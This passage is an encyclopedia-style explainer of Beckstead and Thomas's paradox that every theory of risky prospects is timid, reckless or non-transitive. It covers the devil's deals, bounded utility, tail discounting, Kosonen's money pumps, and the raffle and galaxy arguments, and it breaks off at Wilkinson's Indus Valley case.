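# Timidity about tiny probabilities: Beckstead and Thomas's paradox and the alternative to fanaticism

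## The devil's deals and the three-way choice

In decision theory and ethics, a theory of how to compare risky options is timid if it sometimes permits turning down an increase in a payoff, however large, because taking it would slightly lower the chance of getting the payoff. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, proved that every theory of the value of uncertain options is timid, reckless or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, which many authors call fanatical, any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The result is relevant to any decision that involves small changes in probability and enormous stakes, such as how much to spend on lowering the risk of human extinction.

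Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story. You are on your deathbed and there is no afterlife. God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years, and you die that night.

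| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under one half |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worth accepting on its own, and refusing it looks overcautious, but accepting them all exchanges a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

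In a *Summary* of the working paper, Francis changes the prize from a longer life to lives saved, with each new ticket saving ten times as many. This removes the possible objection that a person would tire of a very long life and so have reason to stop taking tickets. Taking the next ticket seems morally better however many you have taken already.

### The definitions

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A payoff is an amount of some good, counted from a fixed baseline, which in the story is dying tonight. "Ten years with probability 0.999" means a 0.999 chance of ten more years and otherwise the baseline. The good can be years of life, lives saved or centuries of flourishing civilisation, as long as it has no upper limit in principle. A theory is timid or reckless only relative to a kind of payoff and a baseline, so the same theory can be timid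 about extra years for one person and reckless about the number of lives saved.

The usual way to rank prospects is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If every happy year is worth the same, the ticket after *n* trades has an expected value of 10^*n* × 0.999^*n*, or 9.99^*n*, years. Each trade raises that figure almost tenfold, and the final ticket is worth about 10^49,978 expected years. By expected value, every trade is an improvement, and the last ticket is better than the first. Expected utility theory replaces value with a number called utility, which rises with value, though not necessarily in proportion. If utility has a ceiling, some of the devil's later trades are not worth the risk.

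With these terms in hand, the three properties are as follows.

- Timidity: take any standard for when two probabilities count as close together. There are then a finite payoff *x* and two close, positive probabilities, *p* and the slightly smaller *q*, such that *x* with probability *p* is no worse than *y* with probability *q*, for every finite payoff *y*.
- Recklessness: take any finite payoff *x* and any probability *p* above zero. Some finite payoff *y* is then so good that *y* with probability *p* is better than *x* for sure.
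- Non-transitivity: for some prospects A, B and C, A is better than B, which is better than C, and yet A is not better than C.

The definition of timidity fixes the standard of closeness first, so however strict that standard is, a timid theory must include some drop in probability within it that no payoff can make up for. A theory on which a large enough payoff always makes up for losing one millionth of one's chance is therefore not timid. If that theory is transitive, a large enough payoff must also make up for a drop of 0.1 percent, because about a thousand of the smaller drops add up to the larger one.

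The definition of timidity chooses the payoff *y* last, so a refusal counts as timid only if no finite payoff would change it. Turning down ten times as many years for a 0.1 percent drop in probability isn't timidity if the same person would accept a billion times as many. Timidity requires only one such case for each standard, so a timid person could happily make the devil's first 40,000 trades.

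The words "no worse than" cover cases where the safer prospect is better, where the two are equally good, and where the theory does not rank them. A timid theory therefore permits refusing the trade but need not require it. In the abstract of their first working paper, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) wrote that timid theories "recommend" passing up great gains, although their formal definition already had "no worse". They changed this to "permit" in the second version, which the Global Priorities Institute (2021), a research centre at Oxford, released under the same title, and kept "permit" in the published article. Strictly, all three definitions concern which prospects are better, not which one should choose. Beckstead and Thomas are inclined to think that one should often choose the best prospect, but they do not commit themselves to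 this as a general rule.

### Why one of the three must hold

The proof assumes that a theory is neither timid nor non-transitive and derives recklessness.

1. Since the theory is not timid, there is some standard of closeness on which every slight drop has its price. For any payoff *x* and any close probabilities *p* > *q*, some finite *y* with probability *q* is better than *x* with probability *p*.
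2. Pick any sure payoff *x* and any target probability, say one in a trillion. Choose a finite list of probabilities that starts at 1, ends at one in a trillion, and has each entry close to the next.
3. Apply step 1 to the first drop in the list. This gives a payoff that, at the second probability, is better than *x* for sure. Apply it again to that payoff and the next drop, and carry on to the end of the list. The payoffs may have to grow much faster than tenfold, but each of them is finite.
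4. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first. A one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite payoff is better than *x* for sure.

Nothing in the argument depended on which *x* or which target one picked, so the theory is reckless.

A transitive theory also can't be both timid and reckless, given the mild assumption that a good payoff for sure is at least as good as the same payoff with a lower probability. Suppose a reckless theory contained a timid refusal, with *x* at probability *p* no worse than anything at probability *q*. Because the theory is reckless, some *y* at probability *q* is better than *x* for sure. By the assumption and transitivity, *y* at probability *q* is then also better than *x* at probability *p*, which contradicts the refusal.

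One difficulty for step 2 is that a series of small drops might approach some threshold without ever crossing it. For example, the probabilities 0.6, 0.55, 0.525, 0.5125 and so on, where each drop is half the size of the one before, always stay above 0.5. If acceptable drops had to shrink like this near 0.5, the chain would never get there, and a theory could avoid both timidity and recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas rule this out by requiring that closeness be symmetric and that the numbers close to a given probability include everything in some open interval around it. Some numbers just above and just below 0.5 therefore count as close to it, so once the chain is near enough, one step takes it to 0.5 and another takes it past. In mathematical terms, the interval from the target probability up to 1 is compact, which guarantees that finitely many close steps will cover it.

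It is simpler to fix the size of the step. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) states a requirement on rational preference called Non-Timidity. It says that there is some fixed factor below 1 such that, whatever the current payoff and probability, a large enough improvement in the payoff makes it worth multiplying the probability by that factor. His example is a medical procedure with two versions, one slightly more dangerous but with a far better quality of life for those who survive. Repeatedly multiplying by a fixed factor brings any probability arbitrarily close to zero, so no threshold can stop the chain. In 2020, Beckstead and Thomas similarly defined timidity using a fixed percentage drop.

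Beckstead and Thomas's later definition lets the tolerable drop vary from one probability to another. This makes the theorem stronger, because a theory now counts as timid only if it rejects a deal under every such standard, not just under every fixed percentage. The change makes little practical difference. Given transitivity, a finite chain of tolerable drops connects any probability to 99 percent of itself, so a theory that accepts the deals under a variable standard also accepts them under a fixed one, at least for prospects that yield either a prize or the baseline.

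The strength of this argument depends on how firmly one believes that each step in the chain is an improvement. Tarsney points out that an opponent of fanaticism can deny this. He takes the argument to weaken any presumption against fanaticism, since avoiding fanaticism is also counterintuitive. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, goes further and uses the chain as one of several arguments for fanaticism. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability against value.

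Philosophers call arguments of this form spectrum arguments. The best-known ones trade quality against quantity, for instance a slightly worse life against a much longer one, and critics can look for a break along the scale of quality. Such a break is harder to find along the scale of probability, because its numerical structure is well understood and there is no natural line between high probabilities and low ones.

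### Years of suffering

The same argument applies to outcomes worse than the baseline. On a negatively reckless theory, for example, 1,000 years of certain suffering is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some vast but finite number of years. Formally, for any bad payoff *x* and any positive probability *p*, there is a finite payoff *y* so bad that getting *y* with probability *p* is worse than getting *x* for sure.

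Negative timidity says that, however strictly we define "close", there are a bad payoff *x* and close probabilities *p* > *q* such that *x* with probability *p* is no better than *y* with probability *q*, no matter how bad the finite payoff *y* is. Suppose *x* is a million years of suffering, *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 49.95 percent. A person facing a 49.95 percent risk of 10^100 years of suffering could then refuse to reduce the term to a million years, because doing so would raise the risk by a twentieth of a percentage point. Beckstead and Thomas find the negative properties about as counterintuitive as the positive ones, and think their arguments count especially heavily against negative timidity. One reason is that, while someone could believe that happy years lose their value after the first few million, it is hard to believe that years of misery become less bad because so many came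 before.

### From a thesis chapter to a journal article

The paradox first appeared in chapter 6 of Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead was arguing that what matters most is the long-run course of civilisation, and he saw that his assumptions favoured long shots like the devil's last ticket. His version had 10,000 trades, each multiplying the probability by 0.9999, and put the final chance at about one in 20,000. That figure fits a factor of 0.999. At 0.9999 the last ticket would still work about 37 percent of the time, so accepting it would not be reckless for a prize of that size. The later version uses 0.999 and 50,000 trades, which makes the final chance minuscule. Thomas joined as co-author for the working paper and is responsible for most of the revisions and new ideas in the article.

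In his thesis, Beckstead reserved "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He argued that recklessness, which concerns only finite payoffs, leads to fanaticism in this sense when combined with a few further principles. Wilkinson later used "fanaticism" for a condition on finite payoffs that is nearly the same as recklessness, and much of the literature has followed him. Beckstead and Thomas kept the term "recklessness" because "fanaticism" had come to cover several distinct conditions.

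Beckstead and Thomas defend none of the three positions, concluding that "all options seem deeply unpalatable". They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they call becoming more confident in rejecting it a fair reaction, because their paper raises new problems for timidity and recklessness and none for non-transitivity.

### Avoiding both timidity and recklessness

Larry Temkin, who supervised Beckstead's thesis, gave the fullest discussion of abandoning transitivity in his book *Rethinking the Good* (2012). In the devil's case, abandoning transitivity means agreeing that each ticket is better than the one before but denying that the last is better than the first. Francis raises the obvious worry, asking how the last deal could fail to beat the first if the deals keep getting better.

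The standard objection is the money pump. Suppose you also think, as most people do, that the sure year is better than the final ticket. Once you held the final ticket, you would pay a small fee to get the sure year back. You would then accept the devil's 50,000 trades again and end up where you started, minus the fee. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) set out to rebut such arguments, starting from the claim that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, not ordinary non-mental actions. If so, one can reply that the trader makes a defensible decision each time and never gets to decide on the whole series at once, so the final loss does not show that any decision was irrational.

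Giving up transitivity blocks the proof of recklessness, but it doesn't settle which ticket to take when all 50,001 are offered at once. Each ticket except the last is worse than the next one. If no ticket is better than the last, then the last is the only one that isn't worse than some other, and a person who avoids every option that is worse than another must take it and almost certainly die. If the sure year is better than the last ticket, then every ticket is worse than some other, and the ranking doesn't favour any of them.

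In a May 2024 blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the trilemma has a fourth option, which is to stop using formal decision theory when values are huge. He regards the theory as a model for a certain range of decisions, not as a criterion of rationality. He notes that physicists do not apply both quantum mechanics and general relativity to every problem, and that some enthusiasts for decision theory already accept that it fails for gambles with infinite expected value. He thinks one can reasonably disregard the theory's results when probabilities fall below some level, but declines on principle to say exactly where that level lies.

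Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* also compares decision theory at the extremes to a physical theory outside its range, in this case classical mechanics at very high speeds. But Barrett argues that some moderate approaches to decision-making survive the arguments for fanaticism, whereas Schwitzgebel wants no general theory for such cases.

Richard Chappell, another philosopher, objected in the comments that any complete set of verdicts on the devil's tickets, formal or informal, will be timid, reckless or non-transitive, so formality is not the problem. He added that if Schwitzgebel offers no verdicts, Schwitzgebel has given up on the question of what one ought to do. Schwitzgebel answered that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. He said there may be a most reasonable response to the devil, but nobody can know it now, since it is unclear whether a being that lived for 10^500 years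 would still be you or whether years of life simply add up over such a span.

Chappell is right about the logic. The proof uses only judgments that one prospect is better than another, which a person can make without any formal theory. Calling some of the tickets incomparable does not help, because timidity requires only that the safer prospect not be worse. A theory on which a safe prospect is incomparable with every riskier one, on each standard of closeness, is therefore timid by definition. Schwitzgebel's reasons for doubt support withholding judgment about 10^500 years of one person's life, but they are weaker in Francis's version, where the prize is other people's lives and no one has to live longer than usual.

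## Three ways a theory can be timid, and what each costs

A transitive theory that avoids recklessness must be timid, so anyone who holds one has to explain why some trade with the devil is not worth making. Beckstead and Thomas consider three explanations: that extra goods add little value once there are enough of them, that people may reasonably dislike risk, and that very small probabilities deserve no weight. Dislike of risk produces timidity only when it includes a ceiling on utility or a discount on small probabilities.

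### A ceiling on value or utility

If the baseline has utility zero, the expected utility of getting *y* with probability *q* is *q* × *u*(*y*), where *u*(*y*) is the utility of *y*. Expected utility theory is not timid if *u* has no upper bound, because a large enough payoff can then make up for any drop in probability. For any payoff *x* and any probabilities *p* > *q* > 0, some *y* has more than *p*/*q* times the utility of *x*, so getting *y* with probability *q* has a higher expected utility than getting *x* with probability *p*.

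Now suppose that *u* has a ceiling *U*, the lowest level that no finite payoff exceeds. For any probability *q* below 1, some payoff *x* has a utility of at least *qU*, so getting *x* for sure scores at least as high as getting any finite payoff with probability *q*. This holds however close *q* is to 1, so the theory is timid. The same reasoning applies to expected value theory, with value in place of utility.

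Suppose the utility of *x* extra years is *x*/(*x* + 100), which rises with every year but never reaches 1. Deal *n* is the ticket held after *n* trades.

| Deal | Years | Utility of the years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.909091 | 0.997003 | 0.906366 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.990099 | 0.996006 | 0.986145 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.999001 | 0.995010 | 0.994016 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.999900 | 0.994015 | 0.993916 |

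Deal 6 works with probability 0.994015, and every payoff has a utility below 1, so the deal's expected utility must be below 0.994015. Deal 5 already has an expected utility of 0.994016. The agent therefore stops at deal 5, and would do so even if the devil offered 10^1,000,000 years for the next trade.

The 100 in the formula is arbitrary. If it is replaced with ten billion, the agent stops at deal 13. With 10^39,997, she makes 40,000 trades and ends up with about four chances in a billion billion of surviving the night. She is still technically timid, but when utility approaches its ceiling that slowly, she behaves almost recklessly. If it approaches the ceiling quickly, she is very cautious at modest stakes. On the original formula, 100 years have a utility of 0.5, so she would rather have 100 years for sure than an even chance of any finite number of years. Every bounded utility function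 has a point like this, where the agent can turn down a coin flip however large the prize.

Whether a ceiling on value is plausible depends on the good. Bernard Williams argued that extra years of life eventually lose their value for the person living them. Beckstead and Thomas doubt even this, and they find a ceiling harder to believe in for other goods. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, helping *n* people by a given amount is *n* times as good as helping one person by that amount, with no upper limit. Giving priority to the worse off, or adding equality as a further value, does not automatically create a limit either. A defender of timidity can reply that utility has a ceiling even though value does not. The bounded utility function then represents risk aversion about value itself.

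Beckstead and Thomas test this with a fair coin. Option A gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years already bring utility close enough to its ceiling, the extra years in B add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away, so A is better. The agent can't justify this preference by appealing to a tiny probability, because each outcome has a probability of one half.

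How soon this happens depends on the utility function. On the formula above, the utility of 10^10 years is about 10^-8 below the ceiling. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness near the baseline is good, it lowers utility by only about 3 × 10^-10, so B is still better. With 10^12 years in place of 10^10, A is better however many years B offers. Every bounded function ranks A above B when that number of years is large enough.

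Someone willing to refuse the devil may also accept this verdict, at least once the numbers are large enough. If 10^1,000 years are about as good as a life can get, then 10^8,000 years are hardly any better, and a second of misery could reasonably outweigh the difference. This reply is consistent, and it has some appeal for a single person's lifespan. It is much less appealing if the payoffs are lives saved, because it then implies that a second of misery can outweigh saving almost any number of further people.

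A ceiling on the utility of total welfare can also conflict with what is good for each person. Kosonen (2022), in her Oxford doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that bounded theories combined with an additive view of welfare prescribe prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose one policy gives 1,000 people 11 more years each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while another gives ten more years each to 500 of them, picked at random. Each person has an even chance of benefiting under either policy but would gain an extra year under the first, so the first gives everyone better prospects. But if the formula above applies to the total number of years, the first policy scores about 0.495 and the second about 0.980. One could defend the second policy because it guarantees that some people benefit, but that defense requires caring about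 how risks combine across people even when this makes each person's prospects worse.

Bounded theories also favour some long shots, as in a case Beckstead and Thomas call "Lingering doubt". Everyone in Utopia has an extremely good life, and historians have fairly good evidence that people always did, but they cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a grim past. One option would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. The other would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

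Suppose that the formula now applies to the total value of the world, which is a million units if the records are accurate and 100 if they are not, and that the conspiracy theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The option for everyone adds 20 units if the records are accurate, and the option for the few adds one unit if the conspiracy theory is true. The option for everyone then adds about 20 million times as much expected value as the option for the few. But it adds only about 2.0 × 10^-9 to expected utility, while the option for the few adds about 2.5 × 10^-9, so the agent bets on the conspiracy theory.

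A defender can point out that the agent is directing help to the scenario in which the world has most room for improvement, much as people buy insurance against bad outcomes, rather than chasing an enormous prize. That would be a good answer if the people she helps were badly off in that scenario, but they live in Utopia either way, and only the past is different. The defender therefore has to accept that how important it is to help people today depends on how their ancestors lived.

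### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person would rather save ten lives for sure than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Expected utility theory represents this attitude with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. But a concave function can still rise without limit, so risk aversion does not guarantee timidity.

Suppose an agent's utility for *x* years is the base-10 logarithm of 1 + *x*, which for the devil's payoffs is roughly the number of zeros in the number of years. She starts refusing tenfold increases after about a thousand trades. At 10^1,000 years, though, a hundredfold increase would make up for another 0.1 percent drop in probability, and a large enough finite payoff would make up for any drop that leaves her some chance of winning. She is still reckless, since she prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of a number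 of years with ten trillion zeros to 999 years for sure. Within expected utility theory, only risk aversion strong enough to put a ceiling on utility makes an agent timid, and it has all the drawbacks of a ceiling.

Many critics think that expected utility theory misdescribes risk aversion. Lara Buchak developed what Beckstead and Thomas consider the best-defended alternative, risk-weighted expected utility theory, which separates a person's attitude to risk from the utility of outcomes. It adds a risk function *r*, which increases from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. The theory scores a prospect by taking the utility of its worst outcome and adding each step up to a better outcome, with each step multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utility equals the number of lives saved, an even chance of saving nine or eleven scores 9 + (1/2)² × 2, or 9.5.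 Saving ten for sure scores 10, so the agent is risk-averse even though every life adds the same utility.

A simple bet that pays *y* with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves the baseline, scores *r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*). Squaring the probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of only one in a trillion, but it still favors every one of the devil's trades. If utility equals years, deal *n* scores 10^*n* × 0.999^(2*n*), or about 9.98^*n*, so each trade multiplies the score by almost ten. The last ticket scores more than 10^49,956, compared with 1 for the sure year. The same problem arises with any increasing risk function, because it gives every positive probability some positive weight, and an unbounded utility can grow large enough to make up for any such weight.

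Buchak's theory therefore avoids recklessness only if utility is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas add that risk aversion could not explain the bound, since the risk function already accounts for attitudes to risk. The bound would have to reflect a view about how good the outcomes are. The theory could also be made timid by setting *r* to zero, or infinitesimally close to it, for small probabilities. Buchak's formal theory excludes this option, which amounts to a form of discounting.

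### Ignoring small probabilities

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended the idea, and Monton named it Nicolausian discounting. In its common form, one ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold.

This rule fails when every outcome is improbable. Suppose you will get some number of happy years, chosen at random between zero and one. Each exact number has probability zero, so under this rule you would ignore everything that could happen. The rule's results also depend on how finely you describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but if those years could go in a million equally likely ways, each way has a probability of one in two million. With a threshold of one in 100,000, an offer that is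 attractive when the ten years count as one outcome becomes worthless when each way is counted separately. Monton supplements the rule with dominance reasoning, on which you choose an option that does at least as well whatever happens. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this does not help when one option is better in almost every case but not all.

They repair the rule by looking at the extremes of a prospect instead of its individual outcomes. An outcome is in the right tail if the chance of getting it or a better one is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of getting it or a worse one is. Tail discounting ranks prospects by their expected value given that the outcome falls in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. In the random-year example, this removes a thin slice from each end and leaves an average of half a year. Describing outcomes more finely no longer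 causes trouble, because the rule adds up the chances of all outcomes at least as good, or at least as bad, as a given one.

With a threshold of 0.00001, an agent who discounts tails accepts the devil's deals up to number 11,507, which works with probability 0.0000100017. Deal 11,508 would work with probability 0.0000099917, and she refuses it whatever the prize. By then she has traded a sure year of life for a gamble with a 99.999 percent chance of dying that night. She isn't reckless in the defined sense, but she has still taken the kind of bet that made recklessness look unreasonable.

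Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a probability of 0.000011. If value has no ceiling, any sure payoff is worse than that chance of some larger finite payoff, and a bet at 0.000011 is almost as objectionable as one at 0.00001. A higher threshold rules out more long shots but also makes the agent ignore ordinary dangers. With a threshold of one in 1,000, she would ignore a one-in-2,000 chance of being killed, except to break ties.

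Tail discounting does better than bounded utility in the coin-toss case, where it agrees with expected value theory that 10^80 years are worth an extra second of misery. Its strange implications arise near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas show that it implies what they call threshold timidity, meaning that a payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than any positive payoff with a probability above it. For example, a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is a trillionth of a percent above it. Bounded utility avoids this, since for any two payoffs the larger one is better once the probabilities are close enough. The negative version of threshold timidity is even worse, because an agent could accept a risk of 10^80 lives of suffering just below the threshold to avoid a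 risk of one such life just above it.

### A threshold that moves

One response is that "tiny probability", like "small city", is a vague term with no exact boundary. Martin Peterson suggested this in 2002 about risks small enough to neglect, and Beckstead and Thomas grant that it might lessen the problem of long shots just above the threshold. Keven Bisson, a doctoral student, develops the response in a draft paper, *In Defense of Timidity*, the subject of McGill University's *Work-in-Progress Session* (2024). Bisson rejects a ceiling on the value of additional lives and defends tail discounting with a "range threshold". The usual threshold might be one in a trillion, but it could fall anywhere between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion, depending on the comparison.

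Bisson allows the threshold to move when an option whose probability is within the range but below the usual threshold has a far greater expected value than one above it. The threshold may also move when it falls between the nearly equal probabilities of two options with similar payoffs. Bisson also allows negligible payoffs to be discounted even when they are likely. These rules answer a case from Wilkinson, in which a discounter cannot prefer an astronomical payoff with a probability just below the threshold to something trivial, such as avoiding a mosquito bite, with a probability just above it. Bisson either lowers the threshold slightly or discounts the mosquito bite.

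The difficulty is that a threshold which moves from one comparison to the next can produce a cycle. Consider three options, using Bisson's figures:

- X: a one-in-a-million chance of saving one life.
- Y: a chance just above one in a quadrillion of saving 10^50 lives.
- Z: a chance just below one in a quadrillion of saving 10^60 lives.

Y is better than X, because Y is within the range and has a vastly greater expected value. Z is better than Y, because both fall below the usual threshold and expected value then breaks the tie. But X is better than Z, because Z is below the whole range and must be discounted, while X is above it and can't be discounted. This way of being timid therefore gives up transitivity, the principle that made timidity necessary. Bisson could avoid the cycle by counting Y, but not Z, when comparing the two, but the sharp boundary would then return at one in a quadrillion.

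### Kosonen's money pump

Discounting also leaves an agent open to exploitation. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that discounting violates two standard axioms of expected utility theory, Independence and Continuity, and that both violations allow money pumps. Under Independence, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided the alternative is the same in both cases.

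For example, suppose the threshold is 0.00001 and a gamble has a 0.00002 chance of saving a billion lives. A discounter prefers the gamble to saving one life for sure, since its probability is above the threshold. But if both options first depend on a draw that succeeds one time in four, the gamble's overall probability falls to 0.000005, so she ignores it and prefers the one-in-four chance of saving one life.

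Suppose she has that one-in-four chance and knows that, if the draw succeeds, someone will offer her the gamble in exchange for the life. She foresees that she will accept, because by then the gamble's probability will be back up to 0.00002. Before the draw, though, she considers the gamble worthless, so she will accept, say, a 24 percent chance of saving the life instead of 25 percent to have the offer withdrawn. Yet she could have kept the full 25 percent by declining the offer when it came.

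She can escape by deciding in advance to decline and keeping to that plan. Kosonen, whose thesis examines this strategy (called resolute choice) and several others, still regards the Independence money pump as a difficult challenge for discounters. Resolute choice requires the agent to turn down a gamble that, when she chooses, she considers better than what she has. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), finds the case for Independence compelling and the case for Continuity less so. Expected utility theory with a ceiling satisfies Independence and avoids this pump. Buchak's theory does not satisfy Independence in general, so anyone who defends tail discounting as an extreme version of her theory also needs an answer to the pump.

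Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z with a high enough chance of X is better than Y. A sharp threshold violates this when X is a bet right at the threshold, because mixing in any chance of Z pushes the bet below it. Bisson proposes replacing the threshold with a smooth curve along which the weight of a probability falls to zero. To avoid recklessness, the curve has to reach zero at some positive probability. An exponential curve, which Bisson also allows, can stay above zero at every positive probability, and the theory is then as reckless as Buchak's is with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and unbounded utility. If the curve does reach zero, the Independence money pump still works, because a preliminary draw can still move a gamble from a probability that counts to one that doesn't.

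## Arguments against every timid theory, and what timidity avoids

Bounded utility and tail discounting have their own problems, but Beckstead and Thomas also give two arguments against every transitive timid theory, however its supporters explain the timidity.

### The raffle

When the devil offers a larger prize at a slightly lower probability, a timid person can reply that the prize is already enormous, so even a slight drop in the chance of getting it is a serious loss. This reply is weaker against the raffle argument, in which each loss is small.

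Suppose a golden ticket has a 0.1 probability of coming up in a raffle, and a machine will save 1,000 lives if it does. Suppose also that, on some timid theory, this is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any finite number of lives. Now change the machine so that, when the ticket comes up, it saves 10,000 lives if it works and only 999 if it fails, which happens one time in a hundred. The next version saves 100,000 lives if it works and 998 if it fails, and so on for 1,000 steps.

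| Steps taken | Lives saved if the machine works (probability 0.099) | Lives saved if it fails (probability 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,003 | 0 |

Each step loses at most one life in one outcome and multiplies the lives saved by ten in another that is 99 times as likely. If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity the last version is better than the first. But the last version is a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, which on this theory is no better than the first. Anyone who holds the theory must therefore say that at least one step is not an improvement, however many extra lives it offers. Otherwise one could raise the numbers until every step was an improvement.

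Someone who thinks utility has an upper limit will reject a step once success is already good enough. Suppose the utility of saving *x* lives is *x*/(*x* + 10). The original machine then has an expected utility of about 0.09901, which a 0.099 chance of saving lives can't match, however many lives it would save. An agent with this utility function accepts the first five steps, after which the machine saves 100 million lives if it works and 995 if it fails. She refuses the sixth, and would refuse it even if success then saved 10^1,000,000 lives. If she already accepts that a second of misery can outweigh 10^80 years of happiness in a coin-toss gamble, this refusal should not trouble her much more.

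Tail discounting gives sensible answers about fair coins, but the raffle is a bigger problem for it. If the threshold is 0.00001 and the golden ticket has a probability of 0.00001005, a one percent failure rate pushes the chance of success below the threshold. The tail discounter then ignores what the machine does when it works and judges it by what it does when it fails, so she rejects the first step.

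### Lives in another galaxy

The galaxy argument concerns people our choices cannot affect. It uses three prospects, where *q* is no more than a trillionth of *p* and *N* is a trillion times *n*.

| Prospect | Lives, with probability *p* | Lives, with probability *q* | Lives otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| B | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| C | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

Option B offers a chance of *n* lives, and option C offers a very slightly lower chance of *n* + *N* lives. On any timid theory about the number of lives, C is no better than B in at least one case of this form.

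Suppose the *n* lives in prospect A would be in a distant galaxy that we cannot influence, so A is what happens if we do nothing. Choosing B creates *n* lives with probability *q*, and choosing C creates *N* lives with probability *p*. C therefore offers a trillion times as many new lives at at least a trillion times the probability, yet it is no better than B.

For example, let the utility of *x* lives be *x*/(*x* + 100), with *n* = 10^15, *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 5 × 10^-13. If the distant galaxy may contain 10^15 people, B adds about ten times as much expected utility as C. If we know that it is empty, C adds about a trillion times as much as B.

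Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, traces the argument to a principle he calls Separability: X is better than Y if and only if X together with some distant prospect is better than Y together with the same prospect. He also describes a timid theory that satisfies Separability, on which nearby and distant value each have a ceiling and the utility of the world is their sum. On this theory C is better than B, because the people in the other galaxy don't bring the value here any closer to its ceiling. The drawback is that once distant value is near its ceiling, no number of further happy distant lives could make up for a large loss of life nearby.

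Distant lives can also lead a tail discounter to take a long shot. Barrett compares a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives with speculative research that has a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 lives. A tail discounter chooses the charity. But suppose there is a separate one percent chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever she does. A future that good is no longer in the tail, so the extra 10^-18 chance counts, and she funds the research.

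Barrett is most attracted to a view that avoids this, called difference-making discounting. It discounts tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference to what would have happened anyway, rather than tiny probabilities of enormous totals. The research then loses in both versions, and C beats B when the *n* lives are out of reach. But the ranking depends on what the agent can influence. If the threshold lies between *p* and *p* + *q*, someone who could affect all the lives would rank B above C, while someone who could not affect the distant ones would rank C above B, even though both compare the same possible worlds with the same probabilities.

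Another reply is that it can be reasonable to care about the total. In a case called the Great Escape, Tarsney imagines that a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build one spacecraft with one of two drives, and which drive works depends on which of two equally likely physical theories is true. If the first drive works, the universe is vast and almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, whereas if the second works, the universe is small and we are probably alone in it. As far as we can tell, the choice makes no difference to anyone's chances in life. Tarsney finds it entirely reasonable to prefer the second drive, even at some extra cost, because that choice makes intelligent life much more likely to survive somewhere.

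The galaxy case has the same structure, since C creates lives only if the distant galaxy is inhabited, and B only if it is empty. Tarsney's case makes it hard to insist that distant lives should never matter. But his two drives are equally likely to work and would save the same number of people, so a mild concern about an empty universe can settle the choice. In the galaxy case, that concern has to outweigh a trillionfold advantage in both numbers and probability. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of Separability may be acceptable, but object to timidity because its violations are so large.

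### Research into the Indus Valley

In a related argument by Wilkinson, the unaffected lives are in the distant past and we are unsure how good they were. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some long shot is no better than a safe option, however large the long shot's prize. Whichever option we choose, the world also contains the unknown amount of value in the ancient Indus Valley.

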